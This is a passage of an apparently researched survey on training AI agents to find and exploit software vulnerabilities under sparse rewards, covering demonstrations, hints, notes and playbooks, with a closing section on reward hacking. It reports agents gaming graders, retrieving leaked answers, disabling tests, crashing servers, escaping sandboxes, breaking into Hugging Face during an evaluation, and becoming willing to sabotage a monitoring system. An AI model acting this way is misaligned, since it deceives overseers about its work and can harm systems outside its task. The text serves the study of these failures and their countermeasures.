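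Many competitions shut down their servers afterwards, but participants often publish write-ups of how they solved the challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 6,188 of these write-ups into training data without running any of the challenges. One language model played the competitor. A second, given the write-up and the flag, played the computer's terminal and made up the output of each command. It added a short hint when the competitor kept making mistakes. Training on the resulting 9,464 recordings raised the same Qwen3 model to 33.4%.

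Training on almost 20 times as many simulated recordings thus led to only about five more solved challenges than training on the real ones. The two sets of recordings cover different challenges, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a recording from a real machine is more useful for training than a simulated one. A simulated terminal may be especially unreliable for memory errors, where small details of the output show what went wrong.

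| System | Training data | Result | Protection against leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivEsc-LLM | 2,000 recordings from generated machines | 40.8% → 79.2% after imitation | Removed benchmark values from the generators and scanned every recording |
| CTF-Dojo | 486 recordings from 274 challenges | 22.0% → 31.9% | Removed three challenges that were also in the benchmarks |
| Cyber-Zero | 9,464 simulated recordings | 22.0% → 33.4% | Excluded write-ups from every competition in the benchmarks |
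| Pentest-R1 | Over 500 walkthroughs, then live challenges | 3.0% → 24.2% | None described |

The last column matters because a model can raise its score by reproducing a memorized answer. Pentest-R1 is the most exposed of the four to this problem, because some of its walkthroughs came from Hack The Box, a training platform whose competition also supplied some of Cybench's challenges. The underlying models' pretraining data may also have included public write-ups of the test challenges, but that would have raised their scores before fine-tuning too.

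### Tasks that the teacher cannot solve

When training uses only successful recordings, the student gets no data on challenges that the teacher never solves. The two teachers in CTF-Dojo solved 274 of the 658 challenges, and the other 384 contributed no training data. Binary exploitation, the category closest to exploit development, was among the hardest. DeepSeek-V3, one of the teachers, solved 12% of those challenges without help, compared with 37% of the cryptography challenges.

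Zhuo and colleagues showed models write-ups with the flags removed, which raised the average number of challenges solved across six models from 168 to 217. They found matching write-ups for only 150 of the challenges. The gain was smaller in binary exploitation, where demonstrations were scarcest, and DeepSeek-V3's success rate there rose only to 13.5%.

Changing each challenge's environment between attempts, such as file locations and network ports, also helped. Over four attempts, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges with these changes and 156 with a fixed setup. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that some fixed setups contained mistakes that made every attempt fail. A trainer looking only at the reward couldn't have distinguished such setups from hard tasks.

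They deleted the write-ups from the finished recordings and checked a fifth of them by hand for copied or paraphrased text. That check wouldn't catch a guess that looks lucky but came from reading the answer. Since PrivEsc-LLM learned more from a teacher that had not seen the solution, write-ups are probably best kept for challenges the teacher can't solve without them.

### Choosing easier tasks

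Prakash and Buvanesh eventually got their model to solve the large graphs by changing only the training tasks. Half of the new training set was graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. A model trained only on these smaller graphs reached about 65% on the large ones, so much of the skill carried over without any reward from large graphs. Adding the large graphs to training raised this to about 85%.

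Other easy graphs didn't help, because an easier task has to require the same skill as the hard one. When the easy half had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly, without having to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, which is what a model gets by solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones.

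Brumley proposes ordering security tasks by two kinds of difficulty. The first is how hard the target is to exploit, ranging from toy programs through capture-the-flag challenges and ordinary open-source software to hardened systems. The second is how far the exploit gets, from triggering a flaw to causing a crash, reading and writing memory, and running code. Crashing a browser and taking full control of a toy program are both partial achievements, but an agent learns different things from each.

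The graph results suggest why a trainer would need to watch both. An agent trained only to crash hardened programs would never practise building a primitive, and one trained only on full exploits of toy programs would learn the stages but not the defences that make them difficult on real targets. The graph results come from an artificial puzzle, so they apply here only by analogy, and Brumley reports no experiment comparing his ordering with a random one. He bases the ordering on how people learn, citing a student who went from a beginners' competition to winning Pwn2Own, a professional hacking contest, in two years.

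Generated tasks give a trainer more control over difficulty. Each of PrivEsc-LLM's training machines came with a reference exploit, which a program used to check that the task was solvable. Normann and colleagues cycled through the ten families of weakness without ordering them by difficulty.

The resulting skill was reliable within those families but did not extend to the container escape. Generating more machines of the same ten kinds would probably not have changed that.

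Real vulnerabilities offer more variety. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, tens of thousands of confirmed cases are available from OSS-Fuzz, the Google fuzzing service behind CyberGym. Fuzzers found all of them, so the collection probably contains few of the flaws that random inputs rarely reach.

### How filtering removes the hardest tasks

With so many tasks available, a trainer can test each one first and keep only those that the current model solves sometimes but not always. This saves computation, because a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed provides no signal. But it also discards the tasks the model never solves, which are the ones the trainer most wants it to learn.

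Suppose the trainer runs eight trial attempts at each task. The model has a 66% chance of failing all eight on a task with *p* = 0.05, and a 92% chance on one with *p* = 0.01. The filter removes tasks with *p* = 0.95 as often as those with *p* = 0.05, but removing them loses little because the model already solves them almost every time.

Filtering only once causes the greater loss. If training on other tasks later raises a discarded task from *p* = 0.01 to 0.2, about 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, so the task would be useful but would no longer be in the training set. A trainer can retest discarded tasks from time to time, though this is expensive for exploits. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per attempt on ExploitGym, and at that rate eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost $280,000.

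Filtering also helps by removing broken tasks and flaws that nobody can exploit. With a working reference exploit, like those that come with the generated machines, the trainer could tell which discarded tasks are worth retesting.

### Starting partway through a solution

Hints make a hard task easier without replacing it. In the simplest version, the trainer gives the model the first part of a correct solution and asks it to finish. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that the success rate rises almost steadily with the length of this prefix, from near zero with no prefix to near 100% with a long enough one.

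The earlier example of an exploit with twenty decisions shows why. An agent that makes each decision correctly 80% of the time completes the whole exploit about 1.2% of the time. If the trainer makes the first 17 decisions for it, it succeeds 51% of the time. Once it has learned the last three, the trainer can make only the first 14, then fewer, until the agent solves the whole task alone.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* automatically adjusts the prefix length during training to hold the success rate near a target. It gives harder problems longer prefixes and shortens all prefixes to zero by the end. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) starts without hints. If every rollout on a problem fails, the next pass reveals a fixed fraction of the reference solution. Because some hints don't help, the method trains on a hinted answer only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones.

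In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), the prefixes come from correct solutions that earlier models produced. The model continues from these prefixes but isn't trained to imitate them. A fairly small collection of such solutions was enough for the model to learn from problems it almost never solved without a prefix. The method still requires one correct solution for each problem.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints. When every attempt in a group fails, the second model receives the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, then proposes several hints aimed at the mistake. The system scores each hint on whether it produces a useful mix of successes and failures, and on whether what the first model learns with the hint is likely to carry over to attempts without one.

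That second criterion addresses the main risk of hints. A reward for a hinted success reinforces what the model does when it has a hint, which may not be what it needs without one. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) reduces hints gradually during training, according to the formula

$$h_t=h_0\,e^{-\lambda tq}$$

where *h*₀ is the initial level of hinting, *t* is the training step, λ is a fixed rate and *q* is the model's success on that problem before reinforcement learning. The hints fade quickest on problems that the model could already solve. But at *q* = 0 the exponent is zero, so if trainers followed the formula exactly, hints would never fade on a problem that the model had never solved.

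Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust hints during training at all. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, favours choosing each hint's length once and keeping it fixed. It argues that adaptive hints keep shifting training towards whichever cases currently look hardest. With fixed hints, the share of groups without a signal ended at about 12% and 17% in two settings.

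### Hints for exploit tasks

Apart from the work on recommendations, these experiments tested hints on reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics. The security studies above used hints only to collect demonstrations, so it is unclear how well hints would work during reinforcement learning on exploits.

A mathematical solution is text, so a model can continue from any point in it. Starting partway through an exploit is harder, partly because the agent's earlier commands change the state of a machine. A trainer would have to repeat those commands or restore a saved copy of the machine. Repeating them may not give the same result, because random memory addresses change the output that later steps depend on.

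A solution may also be unavailable, as for some of ExploitGym's flaws, or hard to divide into hints. CyberGym has a PoC for every task, but an agent given the first third of an input file doesn't get a third of the reasoning behind it. A more natural hint would be a completed stage, such as a working primitive from which the agent builds the rest of the exploit.

Some security tasks include permanent hints, such as the triggering input in ExploitGym and the function name in Xiaomi's training tasks. An agent that always gets this information does not need to learn how to find it, so a trainer who wants to teach that skill would eventually have to withdraw the hint.

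### Skill from general training

Success can also become more common without any security training. In the tests by Normann and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached its 99.2% success rate without being trained by them for the task. Size alone helped less. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained root in 51.7% of attempts, compared with 79.2% for the 4-billion-parameter student after imitation.

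A test in Cyber-Zero seems to show the opposite, that programming skill does not carry over to security. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained to repair software. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none of the security challenges, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7%, compared with 23.2%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging and code-completion skills do not transfer to security.

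That conclusion is too broad. They also report that the smaller model could no longer follow basic instructions outside its usual task, which points to overly narrow training. After fine-tuning on the Cyber-Zero recordings, the smaller model scored 16.7%, while the ordinary model scored 16.8% with the same recordings. The larger pair scored 26.3% and 27.9%. Training on software repair apparently gave these models no lasting advantage in security and did little lasting harm. These were small models from 2025, and a large model trained on many kinds of task may behave differently.

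Benchmark scores alone can't show how much of the exploit skill of leading models such as Claude Mythos Preview came from general gains in coding and reasoning. Some AI companies do train on security tasks. Xiaomi describes its own, and Brumley supplies environments to several others, though he doesn't claim full credit for their models' progress. A clean test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with security tasks and one without, and compare their exploit skill.

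The answer affects how much sparse rewards matter. If exploit skill comes mostly from general training, a company can wait until its next model succeeds on a fair share of exploit tasks, when an ordinary pass-or-fail reward will be informative. If it depends mainly on security training, the company has to find demonstrations, easier tasks or hints for each new kind of target. Even in the first case, some targets, such as Irregular's elite challenges, would remain out of reach for a time.

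## Learning from failed attempts without a reward

Demonstrations, easier tasks and hints make success more common, but an agent can also learn from failed attempts if something records what it observed. In a rollout with zero reward, the agent may still have found that the program rejects a certain kind of file, or that very large inputs only make it time out. With a summary of those findings in its context, the agent can use them on its next attempt.

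In policy-gradient notation, the model chooses an action with probability π_θ(*a* | *s*). Training changes the weights θ, while notes change *s*, the text the model has seen so far. Notes therefore need neither an advantage nor a successful rollout for comparison, but they affect the model only while they are in its context. A playbook, a document of general advice that the agent reads at the start of every task, also changes *s*, but it carries over between tasks as trained weights do.

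| | Notes on one task | Playbook | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | File locations, rejected inputs, failed ideas | Procedures and common mistakes | Habits that raised the reward in training |
| How long it lasts | Until the task ends | Until someone edits it | Until further training |
| Use on other tasks | Little | Similar tasks | Similar tasks |
| Use by other models | Yes | Yes, with uneven results | Only through what the trained model writes |

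### Why independent attempts repeat the same ideas

Independent attempts by one model all start from the same context, so the model keeps picking the ideas that look most plausible. Suppose it picks one idea 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each, and only one of those four works. Eight independent attempts have a 34% chance of trying the right idea at least once. If each attempt instead uses notes from earlier ones to avoid ideas that have failed, five attempts are enough to try all five ideas.

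Ruling out an idea in the agent's notes after one failure assumes that one attempt is a fair test. If the right idea works only half the time because it is hard to carry out, the agent will discard it half the time.

Du and colleagues saw this repetition on CyberGym. In all eight independent attempts on a flaw in the programming language mruby, the agent submitted small variations on the same idea, and none caused a crash. On another flaw, in a text-layout library, the agent kept targeting the same mechanism across independent attempts, while an agent with notes from its failures moved on from that mechanism and succeeded on its eighth attempt.

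*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a simple agent run with four different models on capture-the-flag challenges, penetration tests and known web vulnerabilities. Going from four independent attempts to 16 raised the share of solved tasks by only 1.4 percentage points on average.

### Notes between attempts on CyberGym

Du and colleagues compared several ways to use up to eight attempts on each of 200 CyberGym tasks held out from training. In the notes-only version, the agent received a short summary of its earlier failures before each new attempt. Mastermind added the trained planner, which turned those notes into a new strategy for the acting model.

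| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.5 | Rollouts with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.0% | – | 23.5% | 200 |
| Eight independent attempts | 42.5% | 54.5% | 63.0% | 1,600 |
| Eight independent attempts with static analysis | 43.0% | 61.0% | 70.5% | 1,600 |
| Notes carried forward | 53.0% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 753 |
| Notes and an untrained planner | 45.0% | 58.5% | 72.5% | 619 |
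| Notes and the trained planner | 60.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 560 |

With GPT-5.5, notes raised the success rate from 63.0% to 77.0%. After two attempts, the agent with notes had already solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 38.5% for independent attempts.

The rollout counts exaggerate the savings because the methods with notes stopped as soon as they solved a task, while the method with independent attempts always ran all eight. We can work out from the success rates after one, two and eight attempts that stopping early would have cut the 1,600 independent rollouts to between about 850 and 1,090. The agent with notes still used fewer rollouts, at 753, and solved 28 more tasks.

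Du and colleagues also argue that learning from failures is better than giving the agent more information at the start. In one test, GPT-5.5 received the sanitizer report, the patch and the patched source code, and solved 60.0% of the tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 23.5% in an ordinary first attempt. With notes, it solved 77.0%, but had up to eight attempts per task.

### A trained planner and a frozen acting model

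The notes record facts about one program, such as which file contains the flaw. Du and colleagues wanted the planner's weights to hold habits useful across many programs, such as reading the source before building an input. They left the acting model frozen, which also let them use commercial models whose weights they could not change.

With GPT-5.5, a typical strategy is roughly 190 times shorter than a rollout, which makes credit assignment easier. But each strategy got only one rollout in training, so the trainer could distinguish bad strategies from bad attempts at good ones only by averaging over many strategies.

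The first attempt shows most clearly what the planner learned, because there are no notes yet. With the trained planner, first-attempt success rose from 23.5% to 47.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 22.0% to 35.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 mini, the success rate was 24.0% with strategies from an untrained model, almost the same as the 23.5% with no strategy.

The planner trained only on rollouts by GPT-5.4 mini, but it also helped GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 without retraining, because its strategies are in plain text. A strategy that names a part of the code to inspect is useful to any model that can follow it.

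The planner's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. Together, the three acting models solved 79 more tasks with the trained planner than with the untrained one, but only 37 more than with notes and no separate planner. Adding the untrained planner made results worse, probably because a fairly small model was choosing strategies for stronger ones. The untrained planner may also have had fewer attempts. With GPT-5.4 mini, it left 110 tasks unsolved. Eight attempts at each of those plus one at each solved task would total at least 970 rollouts, but the experiment counted only 924.

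With the trained planner, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 14 more tasks than with notes alone, GLM-5.1 on eight more and GPT-5.5 on 15 more. None of these gains is statistically significant on its own in a simple comparison of the two success rates.

For GPT-5.4 mini, Du and colleagues also tested the planner without notes:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trained planner | 85 solved | 106 solved |
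| With the trained planner | 91 solved | 120 solved |

The planner alone added six tasks, notes alone added 21, and the two together added 35. Without notes, the planner seems to have repeated itself even more than the unaided model. If its first attempt also succeeded 35.0% of the time, its later attempts raised the total by only about 10 points, to 45.5%, while independent attempts without a planner gained about 20 points after the first. Training apparently gave the planner better first ideas but less variety, and notes made up for the lack of variety.

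None of these tests separates the effect of strategy-level learning from the effects of supervised fine-tuning and milestone rewards. Training an acting model on the same milestones would help show how much the focus on strategies contributed.

Du and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 costs about $29 per solved task with independent attempts, $11 with notes and $8 with Mastermind. Stopping early would cut the $29 to between $15 and $20. The estimates also leave out training. Based on their figures for GPT-5.4 mini, one pass through the training tasks would cost about $1,400 in rollouts, slightly more than Mastermind's entire GPT-5.5 evaluation.

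### Revising the agent after each failure

CyberEvolver, Fan and colleagues' system, uses failures to rewrite the agent's scaffold without changing the model's weights. The parts it can edit are the general strategy, the instructions for using the command line, the code that filters what the agent sees, and a library of skills.

After a failed attempt, CyberEvolver uses a language model to summarize the record ten steps at a time. The summaries keep the agent's commands word for word, because a small change in a command can determine whether it works. A second step lists the likely causes of failure and gives the attempt a progress score from 0 to 100. CyberEvolver then makes several revised versions of the most promising agents and runs each on the same target, with at most 16 attempts in total.

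| Benchmark | 16 independent attempts | CyberEvolver |
|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF, capture-the-flag challenges | 25.7% | 38.1% |
| AutoPenBench, penetration tests | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| CVEBench, without a description of the flaw | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| CVEBench, with a description | 30.6% | 37.5% |

These averages over four models come from the *CyberEvolver* project page. The gain is largest on the penetration tests, although that benchmark has only 33 tasks.

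Written lessons don't always help. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, a method from outside security that refines a shared playbook from feedback. It did worse than 16 independent attempts in ten of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and better in three. The paper is inconsistent about whether ACE had four attempts or 16, but ACE's average was also below that of four independent attempts on three of the four benchmarks. Fan and colleagues argue that security targets differ too much for one shared set of lessons, and that a single sequence of revisions can compound earlier mistakes.

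### EVOHUNT's written playbook

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) had more success with a playbook in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*. Their system, EVOHUNT, starts with an empty playbook and improves it over hundreds of cases. One agent searches a program for vulnerabilities, a second compares the first agent's findings with a published security advisory that the first can't see, and a third edits the playbook to address the failures.

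Before an edit takes effect, the current playbook and the edited one both run on the next batch of up to ten new cases plus a few old ones, and the one with the higher score is kept. Finding the right flaw counts for 70% of the score and reproducing it counts for 30%, with half credit available for each.

Wang and colleagues built the playbooks from 813 advisories published between January 2023 and December 2025, then tested them on 371 from January to April 2026. All the advisories described serious flaws that an agent could reproduce on a local machine. The date split keeps the test answers out of the playbooks, although a quarter of the test repositories also appeared in the playbooks' training set. It gives less protection against the possibility that a model may have learned the answers from its own training data, since GLM-5.1's runs to January 2026.

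| Agent | Playbook | Found the target flaw | Showed a full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Empty | 6 (1.6%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 (6.2%) | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | Empty | 36 (9.7%) | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 (11.3%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Empty | 9 (2.4%) | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GPT-5.4 | 19 (5.1%) | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GLM-5.1 | 24 (6.5%) | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Empty | 4 (1.1%) | 4 |
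| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GPT-5.4 | 7 (1.9%) | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GLM-5.1 | 17 (4.6%) | 7 |
| OpenAI Codex Security | – | 34 (9.2%) | 13 |

GPT-5.4 improved most clearly, from four full exploits to 23. GLM-5.1 found only six more target flaws with its playbook, which could be chance, though it also proved more of them with a working exploit. Even with an empty playbook, GLM-5.1 found slightly more target flaws than Codex Security, a commercial product. Wang and colleagues emphasize that GLM-5.1 with its playbook beat Codex Security, but its lead in target flaws is therefore little evidence that the playbook helped.

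The two playbooks ended up with different styles. GPT-5.4's playbook limits the search to a few parts of a program at a time and rejects any finding without a working exploit. GLM-5.1's playbook has more than thirty reminders to list everything or keep looking. The second style helped the smallest model more, perhaps because it leaves fewer decisions to the agent. The Qwen agents also received a short extra file that adapted the playbook to their habits.

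Findings that don't match the target can still be real vulnerabilities, so the success rates understate how much the agents found. In a manual check of such findings, none of the 25 from GPT-5.4 with its playbook was false, compared with 29% of the sample without it. GLM-5.1's false-finding rate was about 45% with or without a playbook. Developers had confirmed 28 new vulnerabilities across 18 projects when the paper appeared, and Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* reports six more since.

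Wang and colleagues paid $1,400 for a month of subscriptions to build both playbooks. Running two playbooks on every training case, including repeated cases, would take about 2,000 audits per model. At list prices, the median cost per case was about $2 for GPT-5.4 and $1.60 for GLM-5.1, so the audits would cost roughly $7,000 for both models together. Using a finished playbook costs little more than running the agent without one, and the Qwen models cost an estimated $0.50 to $0.80 per case.

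Each playbook came from a single run, so another run could turn out differently. In 2% to 7% of cases, an agent found the target with an empty playbook but missed it with the evolved one, probably because the playbook led it to look elsewhere. The final judge was GPT-5.4, one of the models under test. Wang and colleagues did not compare their playbooks with one written by human experts for the same agent. Ziyue Wang told Help Net Security that such a comparison is difficult because many of the best expert workflows are proprietary.

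### Turning feedback into weights

Some methods use written feedback to update the model itself. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model makes an attempt and receives text explaining what went wrong, such as an error message. The same model with that text in its context acts as the teacher, and training moves the model's original predictions towards the teacher's.

For example, a model might give one file format a 40% probability before an attempt and 5% after reading that the program rejected it. Training lowers the 40% towards 5%, so every token in a failed rollout can contribute to the weight update even though the reward is zero. On hard tasks with binary rewards, this method needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions equally often.

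*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to produce its improved second attempt without first receiving feedback. The method still uses a reward to judge the second attempt, so some of those attempts must score better than others.

Self-distillation also depends partly on success, because the teacher usually sees successful attempts at the same task from the same batch as well as the feedback. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the training signal weakens when such successes are scarce. Its remedy is to give the teacher written reflections on failures and a lasting playbook. For exploits, this would work only if the model can correctly explain its failures, which is difficult when the target closes the connection or crashes without a report.

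### Reminders during an attempt

The reminders that Lee and Brumley tested on EXPLOITBENCH are a simpler kind of feedback and contain no information about the flaw. Besides prompting the agent to submit its work, Lee and Brumley told it after 75% of the turns to concentrate on its best remaining option, and asked it to continue if it stopped early.

The reminders helped GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's decline may be partly technical, because failed calls to the model roughly tripled and ended many attempts early. Gemini also reached the faulty code for only 29 flaws, down from 40.

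Claude Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21, but ran its own code on only 16, down from 18, and its average cost per attempt rose from $204 to $299. The reminder to concentrate on one option may have helped it reach intermediate stages while making it less likely to finish, although a difference of two flaws could easily be chance.

### Useful notes and misleading ones

A wrong note affects every later attempt that uses it. If an agent gives up on a flaw and records that nobody can exploit it, the next attempt may end even sooner. Each of the memory systems above therefore relies on an outside check. Mastermind records CyberGym's verdict with each strategy, CyberEvolver stops when a program confirms success, and EVOHUNT compares findings with published advisories.

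Such checks are easiest to get for known flaws. CyberGym's verdict requires a patched build, which doesn't exist for an unknown vulnerability. An agent looking for new flaws could still record whether the program crashed, but it might then spend several attempts refining the wrong crash.

Sparse rewards also make it hard to choose between sets of notes (playbooks). An EVOHUNT batch has about 12 cases. With their finished playbooks, the two main agents found the target flaw in 6% to 11% of test cases. At that rate, each playbook gets about one success per batch. Partial credit helps a little, but luck probably decides many comparisons. The editing agent has better information because it receives a report based on the correct answer to each case.

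## How agents game security rewards, and the countermeasures

Every way of giving an agent more feedback relies on some check of its work, and an agent can learn to earn a high reward by passing the check without doing the intended task. This is called reward gaming, or reward hacking. The agent doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward, including shortcuts the trainer overlooked.

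Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward *R*, which measures what the trainer wants, with a proxy *R̃*, the imperfect substitute used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two strategies π and π′ for which

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi)>J_{\tilde R}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi)<J_R(\pi')$$

where *J* is the expected total reward. Switching from π′ to π then raises the agent's score while making its real performance worse.

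Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense. If all strategies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy that ranks strategies differently from the true reward is hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant. Suppose a fraction *x* of attempts truly succeed and a fraction *y* take a shortcut that earns partial credit *c*. The true reward averages *x* and the proxy averages *x* + *cy*. A strategy that gives up one success for more than 1/*c* extra shortcuts scores higher but performs worse. Reducing *c* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of shortcuts needed to offset a lost success from two to ten, but the proxy is still hackable.

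The definition is strict because it requires only that two such strategies exist, not that training would find them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a positive guarantee by comparing only two strategies, the best one under its corrected reward and a reference strategy.

Agents in security training are unusually likely to find such strategies because they are learning to find behaviour that a program's designers didn't intend, and the grader is also a program. An agent that gets better at exploiting software may also get better at exploiting its grader, whereas getting better at algebra doesn't automatically make a model better at fooling an answer checker. The same technique can be part of the assigned task when the agent uses it on the target and cheating when it uses it on the grader.

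### Why a rare reward favours shortcuts

Suppose a shortcut always works and earns a fraction *c* of the full reward, while an honest attempt earns the full reward with probability *p*. The shortcut earns more on average whenever *c* is greater than *p*. If honest attempts succeed half the time, the shortcut has to earn more than half the full reward to be the better choice. At *p* = 0.01, a shortcut that earns 2% of the full reward is better than an honest attempt.

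The rarity of real successes also affects which behaviour the trainer sees first. If the model finds a shortcut in one rollout in 1,000 and solves the task as intended in one in 100,000, the trainer will see about 100 shortcuts for every real success. If the model solved the task as intended in half of its rollouts, with the same shortcut rate, there would be 500 real successes for every shortcut.

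GRPO's group comparison adds to the problem. If four rollouts in a group of eight succeed honestly and one earns full reward through a shortcut, all five get an advantage of about +0.77. If only the shortcut succeeds, it gets about +2.65. Once the model takes the shortcut nearly every time, whole groups earn full reward and every advantage in them is zero, so the reward no longer pushes the model towards an honest solution.

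Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the extreme case, in which honest work gets no reward. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Correct programs failed these tests, but the model could still pass by gaming them. In the runs where it learned to game the tests, it did so on nearly every attempt by the end of training, which normally lasted 24 steps. The prompt described the available shortcuts, so the experiment can't show how quickly a model would find them unaided.

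### What agents game

An agent can exploit a badly chosen reward, or it can exploit gaps in the environment around a reasonable one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates the two because they need different fixes, although the boundary is fuzzy. A trainer has to change which behavior a bad reward encourages, but can often fix a flawed environment by closing the gap.

A reward is flawed if an agent can collect partial credit without making progress. In the second training stage of Pentest-R1, eight harmless commands could earn 0.8, compared with 1 for the flag, and each failed command cancelled out a successful one. An agent that tried eight real attack steps, half of which failed, would get nothing for its commands and would have to capture the flag 80% of the time to earn as much on average. Other rewards described earlier also give credit for things an agent can do without getting closer to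 the goal, such as causing any crash or reporting more vulnerabilities.

Leaked answers are a problem with the environment, because they let an agent retrieve a solution instead of working it out. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of using an AI tool to search records of the centre's past evaluations for cheating. The table gives the share of records in which cheating produced a successful result. These are minimum figures, since the tool may have missed cases.

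| Benchmark | How the agent succeeded | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, capture-the-flag challenges | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Disabled checks or otherwise gamed the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

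On Cybench, CAISI counted three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it tested. Such low rates would have little effect on a benchmark score, but they could matter in training. If agents solved only 1% of the tasks honestly and another 0.3% with answers from the internet, almost a quarter of the rewards would come from those answers. Without internet access, a model can still recall a published exploit from its training data, though recalling a general technique is a normal part of the skill.

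Agents on CVE-Bench gamed the grader by crashing the server, which the grader accepted as evidence of an exploit. Gaming was much more common than on the other benchmarks, perhaps because crashing a server is easier than exploiting the intended flaw. The developers of the public version later made two fixes to prevent shortcuts, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that success rates fell as a result.

More recent models also try to cheat. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating in cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. AISI counts any action outside the task's scope, even if it doesn't lead to a success, so its rates aren't comparable with CAISI's.

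In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an ExploitGym evaluation. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, judged in an August report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the same investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The incident happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't show that sparse rewards in training caused the behaviour.

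Gaming learned in training can spread to other behaviour, though the evidence is mixed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model only to game code tests also made it more sycophantic. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a narrower spread. GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some ways to fool a verifier used other ways more often, whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that learned to game the tests also became more willing to frame a colleague or sabotage a monitoring system. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable in this setting prevented that spread, but not the gaming. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents with a similar message made the spread worse, even though the model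 then spoke favourably of reward gaming. Other teams have trained open models to game coding tests and found little or no broader misbehaviour. None of these experiments trained models to write exploits.

### MiMo-V2.6's countermeasures

Xiaomi's researchers noticed in early experiments that their models tended to game their rewards. All the examples that *MiMo-V2.6* documents come from code repair, where the agent must fix a known bug and is rewarded for passing tests. In each, the agent looked for the published fix outside the task, for example in a newer release of the same software.

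The researchers turned such cases into training examples in which the model recognizes its mistake and continues from the task description. They also cleaned the environments by removing leftover files and later versions of the code that could reveal the solution. During training, they restricted network access and told the agent not to retrieve existing solutions.

Before training, the researchers had a separate "hack agent" search the cleaned environments for remaining shortcuts. It started from shortcuts seen in early experiments and found many that the researchers had not anticipated. They closed these and reran the agent, which found more weaknesses over several rounds. They stopped when the agent could no longer find a working shortcut in any environment.

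A search like this is limited by the ability of the agent doing it. That is a bigger limitation in security than in code repair, because a model that gets better at exploits during training may become more capable than the agent that screened its environments. Xiaomi's researchers therefore kept auditing rollouts throughout training and used what they found to improve the environments.

They also had a grading model compare the attempts at each coding task. When it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, the system set that attempt's reward to zero before computing the advantages. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds honestly, one succeeds by cheating and six fail. Under the version of GRPO used in the earlier examples, the correction raises the honest rollout's advantage from +1.73 to +2.65 and lowers the cheating rollout's from +1.73 to −0.38, so training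 discourages the shortcut.

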